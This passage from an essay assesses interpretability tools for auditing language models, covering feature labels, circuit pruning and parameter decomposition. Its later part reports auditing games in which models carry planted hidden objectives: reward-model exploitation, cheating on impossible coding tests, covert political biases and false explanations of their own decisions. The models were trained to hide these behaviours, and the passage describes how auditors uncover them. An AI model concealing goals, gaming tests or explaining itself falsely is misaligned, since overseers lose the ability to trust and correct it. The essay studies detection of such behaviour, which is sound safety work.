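Training favours the shortcut because adding outputs to one feature increases the penalty less than adding more features. A penalty that counts active features doesn't increase when a feature writes to more layers. Another common penalty depends on the combined length of all a feature's output directions, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Writing equally strongly to nine layers therefore incurs only three times the penalty of writing to one, while using nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

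Evidence from real language models is suggestive. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders showed no such imbalance. The two designs also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT License, a standard software licence, with the word "sell". Separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing those features shifted the model towards "-ing" forms in both the real licence and an invented one. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorized the text.

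The intervention is good evidence that the verb features affect the model's predictions. But nobody knows the full method Gemma uses on this passage, so the cross-layer account could still be closer to the truth. The researchers suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. One reader tried this on a Qwen 3 model and reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

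### Circuits that pruning can create

Pruning a network down to a circuit carries a similar risk, because the search keeps whatever performs the task. In February 2026, Jacob Drori examined this risk in weight-sparse transformers like those Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. On most tasks tested, Drori reproduced their main result that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits than dense ones at the same task error. The circuits also looked interpretable.

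In one of Drori's tasks, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the target to nonsense, so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that scored above 95%. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar error, so the larger circuit was some warning. But an auditor who saw only the 30-node circuit could conclude that the model had learned a rule it had no reason to learn.

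The search can choose 30 nodes from 1,000 in about 10⁵⁷ ways, and it can keep nodes whose effects are cancelled by other nodes in the full model. Suppose four nodes contribute 4, 3, −5 and −2 to a score, for a total of 0. Keeping only the first two gives 7, a strong output that the full model does not produce.

Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. One node had positive activations on male names in the full model but negative activations on female names after pruning. Another node tracked the gender of the first person mentioned in the sentence only after pruning, and a third detected questions only after pruning. In each case, a label based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the full model.

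Pruning also changed how an attention head behaved. In the full model, the head found the name in the sentence. In one pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the nodes the head copied from were nearly inactive on everything except names.

These differences affected predictions on new prompts. Drori used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun by using the first person's name or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

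The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the required accuracy on the pruning prompts. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct word almost no probability on same-gender prompts. An auditor who ran the pruning only once could easily have ended up with one of these circuits.

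Part of the problem may come from normalisation. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation step then scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits larger, as expected. This change improved the circuits' performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it isn't a reliable fix.

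Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. Drori also produced most of these circuits by setting removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with around 100 more nodes for a simple pronoun task.

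### Removing the pieces in the most damaging combination

A stricter test is to remove the supposedly unimportant parts in many combinations, including the worst ones a search can find. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a method for splitting up a network's weights.

They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder Δ:

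W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another, u. The method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, then works like this:

1. A separate network rates the importance of every piece at each token position, from 0 to 1.
2. The researchers scale down pieces rated below 1, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by amounts that a search chooses to do the most damage. The remainder always counts as unimportant.
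3. Training adjusts the pieces and the ratings so that the output changes as little as possible while few pieces count as important.

With importance g, the fraction of a piece that stays in place is

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the whole piece stays. If g is 0, the search can keep it, remove it or leave part of it.

Removing all the pieces labelled unimportant together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they would pass the weaker test, even though removing only one would change the score by 5.

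The weaker test would also accept a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example alone. With all the other pieces removed, the output would match the model's perfectly, even though the pieces have nothing to do with how the model works. The stricter test leaves some of the other pieces in place, where they interfere and spoil the output, so it guards against a version of the false memory in Olah's transcoder.

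### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using 9,972 active pieces. About 205 of these counted as important at an average token position. The next table shows the prediction loss without the remainder and the pretraining compute at which the original model had the same loss.

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
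|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model well. The short explanation that an analyst would read, which uses about 205 pieces per position, is considerably worse and predicts text about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training.

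Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders, which they trained for all four MLPs on activations from the original model. When each transcoder received those activations in testing, the loss rose by as little as 0.18. When each received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly on the original ones, apparently because the later transcoders had learned to correct the earlier ones' errors. The original model doesn't have these errors, so correcting them can't be part of its computation.

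The parameter pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. The best transcoders raised it by less in the setting they were trained for, but consistency across settings matters more to an auditor, because a substitute that copies each step faithfully should work in every setting.

However, a different random start produces quite different pieces. The best matches between whole pieces from two runs had an average similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.01 for random pieces and 0.81 for the output directions of ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an auditor can check that a particular piece affects the output, but can't count on someone else's analysis finding the same piece.

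The damaging search exposes a bigger weakness. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 with 20 search steps, 3.8 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. By 160 steps, removing only pieces that the method rated as unimportant had therefore made the model much worse than random guessing. A report that the decomposition passed such a test means little unless it gives the number of steps.

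### Six pieces or 150

The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, shows what the search can reveal about a single prediction. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction both with and without the damaging search.

| | Circuit of 6 pieces | Circuit of 150 pieces |
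|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the pieces | Without the search | With the search |
| Probability of "her", other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other pieces removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other pieces removed in the most damaging way found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to understand. Four of its pieces carry to the next token the information that "princess" is female, and the other two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Most auditors would probably find this convincing, and random removal would seem to confirm it.

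But the circuit's probability of 0.895 for "her" is suspiciously high, since the full model reaches only 0.586. The six pieces are enough to favour "her", but they leave out the parts of the model that favour other words. Restoring a damaging selection of those parts reduces the probability of "her" almost to zero. The experiment supports the presence claim that the model has a path from "princess" to "her", particularly since removing one piece on that path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". It refutes the absence claim that nothing outside the six pieces matters. Even the 150-piece circuit is incomplete, because its probability for "her" still falls to 0.443.

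### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want the decomposition to survive every possible removal, because of superposition. A network may contain thousands of small circuits that it isn't using on the current input, each of which adds a little noise. The noise mostly cancels, so they would like to call these circuits unimportant. But an unrestricted search could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up instead of canceling. In the earlier example of 10,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs, removing all the negative ones would raise the total from about 1 to about 50.

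That combination would have to be tuned to one input. Someone who edits a model, for example to delete its knowledge of biology, removes the same pieces for all inputs and is very unlikely to hit on such a combination by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore run the search with the same removal settings throughout a batch of text, to find flaws that affect many inputs rather than noise that affects only one.

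This is a sensible restriction, and in the simple noise example it works. With N pieces and B inputs whose noise is independent, a standard result about random matrices limits the typical total to about

0.01 × √N × (1 + √(N/B))

For 10,000 pieces and 128 inputs, the limit is about 10, far below the 50 that a search can reach on one input. With 65,536 inputs, it falls to about 1.4, barely more than the initial noise.

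However, the poor results above already come from a search under this restriction, on batches of 128 passages with 512 tokens each. Noise tuned to one passage can't plausibly explain them, because that passage's divergence would have to average more than 3,200 per token to raise the batch average to 25.3 on its own. The search must have found settings that damage a large part of the batch, which is the kind of flaw the researchers want it to find.

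Their argument could still explain some of the damage. The search can adjust thousands of pieces to suit only 128 passages, so it may partly fit the noise in that batch. Applying the same settings to new text would help distinguish fitted noise from a systematic flaw, because damage from noise should mostly disappear there while damage from a flaw should remain. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they think much higher robustness is achievable.

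They suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals that people will actually make. That suits an engineer who can test an edited model before using it, but it is less suitable for an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour, which may depend on a rare combination of parts that no ordinary edit would disturb. The damaging removals don't show that the deployed model will misbehave, because it runs with all its weights in place. But they do show that the auditor can't yet dismiss the roughly 9,767 pieces that the method rates as unimportant at a typical position.

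## Checking the labels given to neurons and features

A part can contribute to the model's computation and still have the wrong label. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal parts of language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one sparse autoencoder feature from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B "clamping". Before relying on that label, an auditor has to find out when the feature is active, how it affects later layers, and whether "clamping" accurately describes both.

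### How researchers write and score labels

Most automated labels come from a procedure like this:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the part is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, and have it predict how active the part will be on new text.
4. Compare the predictions with the part's real activations.

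The choice of text limits what the label can cover. The examples on Neuronpedia's "clamping" page come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 19% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

Many studies score a label by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real activations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, found that labels written in a single pass often miss some of the concepts a neuron responds to. Their method breaks the activating text into small units of meaning, groups them, and revises each label after checking it against the neuron's activations. The resulting labels had significantly higher correlations.

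Even a high correlation can hide a missing job. Suppose a label perfectly predicts a neuron's main job and omits a second, unrelated one that causes a share v of the variation in its activity. Then

correlation = √(1 − v)

If v is 2%, the correlation is still 0.99.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a wider set of tests. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and wrote a label for each neuron. A judge that read only the label could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A language model could also use the label to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

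In a third test, the researchers removed a neuron and then substituted the activations that a judge had predicted from its label. Where the neuron was strongly active, the substitution repaired 73% of the damage that such a test could repair.

The repair test is the hardest to pass with a vague label, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. A test that uses random text for comparison is much easier to pass. The label "sport" would score well for a neuron that responds only to tennis, because most random passages aren't about sport at all. The test would have to include passages about other sports, such as football, to show that the label is too broad. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron confirms one thing that activates it, but other things may activate it too.

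### Stray activity and missing jobs

Suppose the complaints network has a feature labelled "anger" that is active on 1,000 messages, of which 900 are angry and 100 are calm but typed in capital letters. The 100 calm messages are false positives, so the feature's activity is only 90% reliable as a sign of anger. This weakens presence claims, such as "the network detected this customer's anger". *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that could activate on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and even on text with no logical connection to religion.

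Now suppose the feature is active only on angry messages, but slightly more strongly when the sender has a premium account, and later layers use the difference. The label is correct but incomplete. The presence claim about anger still holds, but an omission like this makes absence claims unreliable. An auditor who searched every label for "premium", found nothing and concluded that the network ignores account status would be wrong.

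The two errors also differ in how common they must be to matter. An auditor making a presence claim can tolerate some stray activity, because they can read the message being audited and ablate the feature to check its effect. A single omission is enough to undermine an absence claim, however rarely it affects the output. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Leaving tornadoes out of the label would hardly change the label's score.

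A label based only on what activates a part can also be incomplete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John". It does this both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention John, so someone searching the labels for what produces that name would miss the neuron.

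### Controlling false discoveries

To limit chance findings when researchers test many features at once, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* compares each feature with its artificial counterpart, called a knockoff. The test used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews:

1. Choose the 512 features with the highest average activity from a dictionary of 32,768.
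2. Generate a knockoff for each, with similar averages and correlations, without looking at whether the reviews are positive or negative.
3. Train one classifier to predict the sentiment from all 1,024 originals and knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes its weights towards zero.
4. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the original's weight, and call the result W.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method uses the lowest threshold t for which

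(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the ratio to stay within 10%, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right statistics, and the paper generates them as if feature strengths followed a bell curve. That assumption is doubtful for sparse features, since the third-strongest feature, for example, was inactive on about 95% of inputs. The 10% limit is therefore approximate, but applying it is still far better than making no correction.

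The paper also treats the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false discoveries among the features that pass, but not the number of relevant features that fail. For example, a relevant feature can fail if another feature carries the same information and the classifier gives all the weight to that one. The initial selection also excluded 32,256 less active features without testing them. An auditor can use the 129 features that passed as good candidates for a claim that sentiment is present, but can't conclude that it is absent from the 383 that failed.

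### Neurons have no remainder, but they still need labels

An MLP's own neurons leave no remainder because, for each token, the MLP adds exactly

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

to the residual stream, apart from any constant term. Each a is a neuron's activation and each w is a fixed list of numbers, the neuron's output vector.

The architecture also guarantees that a neuron's direct contribution to the stream is a multiple of its own w for every input. Retraining could change w, but the neuron would still have only one w. This guarantee doesn't cover what w means or what later layers do with it, which the labels are meant to explain.

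Since an analyst can't read millions of labels for every output, it matters how many neurons a given behaviour needs. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to continue with "have" rather than "has". On each of four versions of the task, they ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. With m for the model's preference for the correct verb, they calculated:

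faithfulness = [m(chosen neurons only) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except the chosen neurons) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Each run fixed the neurons it left out at their average activations. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because the preference remains with the circuit's neurons alone, and 0 for completeness, because the preference disappears without them. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, making it about as small as one built from sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder circuits could also include the unlabelled error term, while the neuron circuits had no error term.

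Neurons looked much worse than features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the MLP's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of ranking neurons closed the rest of the gap.

In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that connected the city to its state, and altering them could change the model's answer. This is good evidence for a label such as "maps cities to states". By contrast, the verb scores would be the same even if every neuron in the circuit had the wrong label.

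### How many neurons have one job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October, Cammarata (2026) argues that most neurons are understandable after all. Neurons in many current models can have strongly positive activations on some text and strongly negative ones on other text, and Cammarata counts these two sides, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

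These figures come from audits that Cammarata calls preliminary. They depend on the analyst's judgement about how many weak activations to include and what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

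The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata noticed that both contain a V shape, and the neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

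A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had similarly suggested that a model might use a concept its human reader doesn't know, such as the entropy of a physical system, in which case the reader would see only a jumble of examples.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent mixtures form as neurons branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These jobs are related, but the label "iy" is still incomplete. Because a label can describe a pole's main job and omit an offshoot, the 90% figure is much more reassuring for presence claims than for absence claims. At the same rates, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

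Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons contribute to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Unrelated facts activate the "John" neuron, but it doesn't count as one of these cases because it contributes the same name each time. The 1% therefore doesn't measure how many neurons respond to unrelated things, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

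They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. An auditor who finds one neuron for a fact should therefore expect others.

Tigges and colleagues concentrated on strong activations, which have the most influence and are the easiest to describe. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts on each run raised its prediction loss by 2.9%, which they consider modest. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier GPT-4 example, cutting training compute by about 44% would raise loss by the same amount. More importantly for an audit, an analyst who ignores weak activations again leaves an unexplained remainder.

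### Objections from other researchers

Cammarata's essay contrasts its estimate with a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay in a newsletter, considers the essay important work but points out that the two figures aren't comparable. The older project scored automated explanations of GPT-2 XL, while the new estimate concerns the poles of a newer and larger model.

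Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning" affects the result far more than the sample size does.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks that definition is too loose and still sees several of Cammarata's examples as polysemantic. He also doesn't think the essay significantly changes the big picture of interpretability. Mowshowitz quotes one reaction, according to which OpenAI employees from outside the field were excited but interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, considered the work merely fine. Mowshowitz's own view is somewhere in the middle.

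Another objection is that labels are tested on too narrow a range of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A label that predicts activity on ordinary web pages could fail on all of these. The post also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

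Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a partial test of this kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons using the neurons' labels, the text that activates them and their effects on the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, so they picked up more than obvious wording, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels are therefore useful for finding relevant neurons, but an auditor can't assume that a text is harmless because those neurons stayed inactive.

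### From single neurons to interactions and attention

Nanda also worries that neurons may matter in combination. In the example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they are active together. Both labels would be correct, but someone reading them would not learn of the plan.

Tigges and colleagues address part of this problem by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. If the neurons labelled "pointed objects" and "socks" together activate a third neuron, that neuron needs a label too, and checking that label could reveal the combination. Cammarata argues that this work gets easier as it proceeds, because each neuron's neighbours limit what it could plausibly mean.

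However, small errors would add up. If each label in a 200-neuron circuit had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 200 were correct would be only 13%.

Attention is harder to cover with neuron labels because attention heads also write to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activations, the attention heads kept running. Like attribution graphs, their ranking method treated the attention patterns as given.

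A head decides how much attention one token gives another by computing a score from both tokens' streams. Leaving out normalisation and everything in the streams that didn't come from neurons, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i at the token the head attends from, and bⱼ is the activation of neuron j at the token it might attend to. The number cᵢⱼ depends on the two neurons' output vectors and the head's weights. If 1,000 neurons are active at each token, the sum has a million terms.

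Suppose the complaints network has one neuron correctly labelled "end of message", with an activation of 2, and another correctly labelled "premium account", with an activation of 3. The pair's effect on where the head attends depends on c, even though the labels stay the same. If c is 0, the pair has no effect. If c is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the attention to the account token by about 20 relative to any other token.

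An auditor can calculate c from the weights. But a million neurons would form up to a trillion pairs for each head, and a claim that premium status never affects attention would have to cover every pair that involves premium status, including pairs with neurons whose labels don't mention it.

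## Measuring how often audits find planted behaviour

Researchers use auditing games to measure how likely an audit is to find a real problem. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is investigate with a fixed set of tools. The detection rate is the share of attempts that find the behaviour. An auditor can't work out this rate from accurate labels and a small remainder. Repeating the game with different tools shows how much each tool helps.

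### A hidden objective in a version of Claude

Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented research paper that attributed 52 biases to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The auditors had to find the objective behind the model's odd behaviour.

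*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the planted behaviour. Four teams are too few to measure a detection rate, because the 95% interval for this result runs from 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the audit, since they now know the answer.

Researchers can repeat an audit with AI agents as many times as they like, starting afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%.

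If the runs had failed independently and the combining step had kept every correct answer, four runs would have been enough to reach 43%. The runs therefore probably tended to miss the same things, or the system lost some correct findings when it combined them. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### AuditBench

Results for one hidden objective say little about others. AuditBench, first released in February 2026, contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others appear only in certain contexts, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two choices:

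- **How to plant the behaviour:** they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
- **How to stop the model confessing:** they trained it either on examples of unrevealing answers or with a stronger method that also penalizes confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The auditor did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

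| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format in which it learned to hide the planted behaviour. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools, which did no better than ordinary chat without it.

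Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools reduced the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

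The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest type, but on the hardest no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody yet knows which type a real model most resembles, so an auditor can't tell which of these figures applies.

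The scoring is also generous, because the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find and could succeed despite being wrong nine times out of ten. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Finding evidence and missing the conclusion

Some tools that produced useful evidence in separate tests didn't help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, if a tool reveals relevant evidence in 80% of runs and the agent draws the right conclusion in 40% of those, the tool leads to the answer in 32% of runs.

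One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri reports described this behaviour directly, but the agents misread it as flattery.

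In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used the tool. A tool can also distract the agent from a method that works. With ordinary chat, agents found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with Petri's reports they found it in only 37. The same reports raised detection of a different behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, from 17 runs to 41.

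When the agent does follow up on a clue, a sparse autoencoder can make a large difference. One type of model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and led the agent to ask about specific policies until the bias showed. With prefilling and a helper, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs. A safety report that lists good tools is therefore weak evidence unless it also gives the auditor's detection rate with them.

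### What an auditor could learn by asking

An interpretability tool can look useful even when it only reveals what an auditor could learn by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test whether a tool reveals more than that. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models were trained to explain their real rule, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest were not trained to give explanations.

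The auditor, a pair of language models, saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. It could also receive the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool for those 10 decisions. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
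| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

These figures are not detection rates, because an auditor could predict many of a model's decisions correctly without finding the rule. An auditor who always guessed the model's more common answer would be right 50–60% of the time.

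Asking the models worked at least as well as any tool when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, only the two gradient-based methods, gradients and relevance patching, helped. Both measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, but relevance patching calculates this in a more refined way. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

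gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor can learn from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the tool adds no such information, the gain is zero, even if the tool reveals a lot about the network.

That seems to have happened with several tools. In the car-buying models, relevance patching gave high scores mainly to facts that were part of the hidden rule. The logit lens converts activations in the middle of the network into word predictions, and its scores depended mainly on which fact it was reading, whether or not the rule used that fact. For example, it could show that the model represented a car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

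Pando is a simplified test, with small models and clearly listed facts. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the poor results more worrying, because a tool that fails in such an easy setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. The argument is reasonable only if the training that planted the rules didn't make the models harder to interpret than ordinary ones.

### Reading activations as text

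In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions sometimes included false details, such as quotations that were not in the original passage.

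In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic tested the tool on the version of Claude with the hidden objective. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool and in less than 3% without the tool, even when it had other interpretability tools.

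In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the text describing the model's activations. The text described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it. Finding the motive from activations is an advance because someone auditing a real model may not have its training data, and even if they do, the data may not contain an obvious clue.

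The advance does little to support claims that a model has no planted behaviour. With a 10% prior and no false alarms, a clean result from an audit with a 12% detection rate lowers the risk only to 8.9%, by the formula given earlier. Even with AuditBench's best average, 58.0%, the remaining risk would be 4.5%.

The 12% may also be too high for an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. Without the earlier research, an auditor would have had to guess the layer or try several.

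The tool-to-agent gap appeared here too. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with access to all the data mainly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to have started.

### How many tests a low miss rate needs

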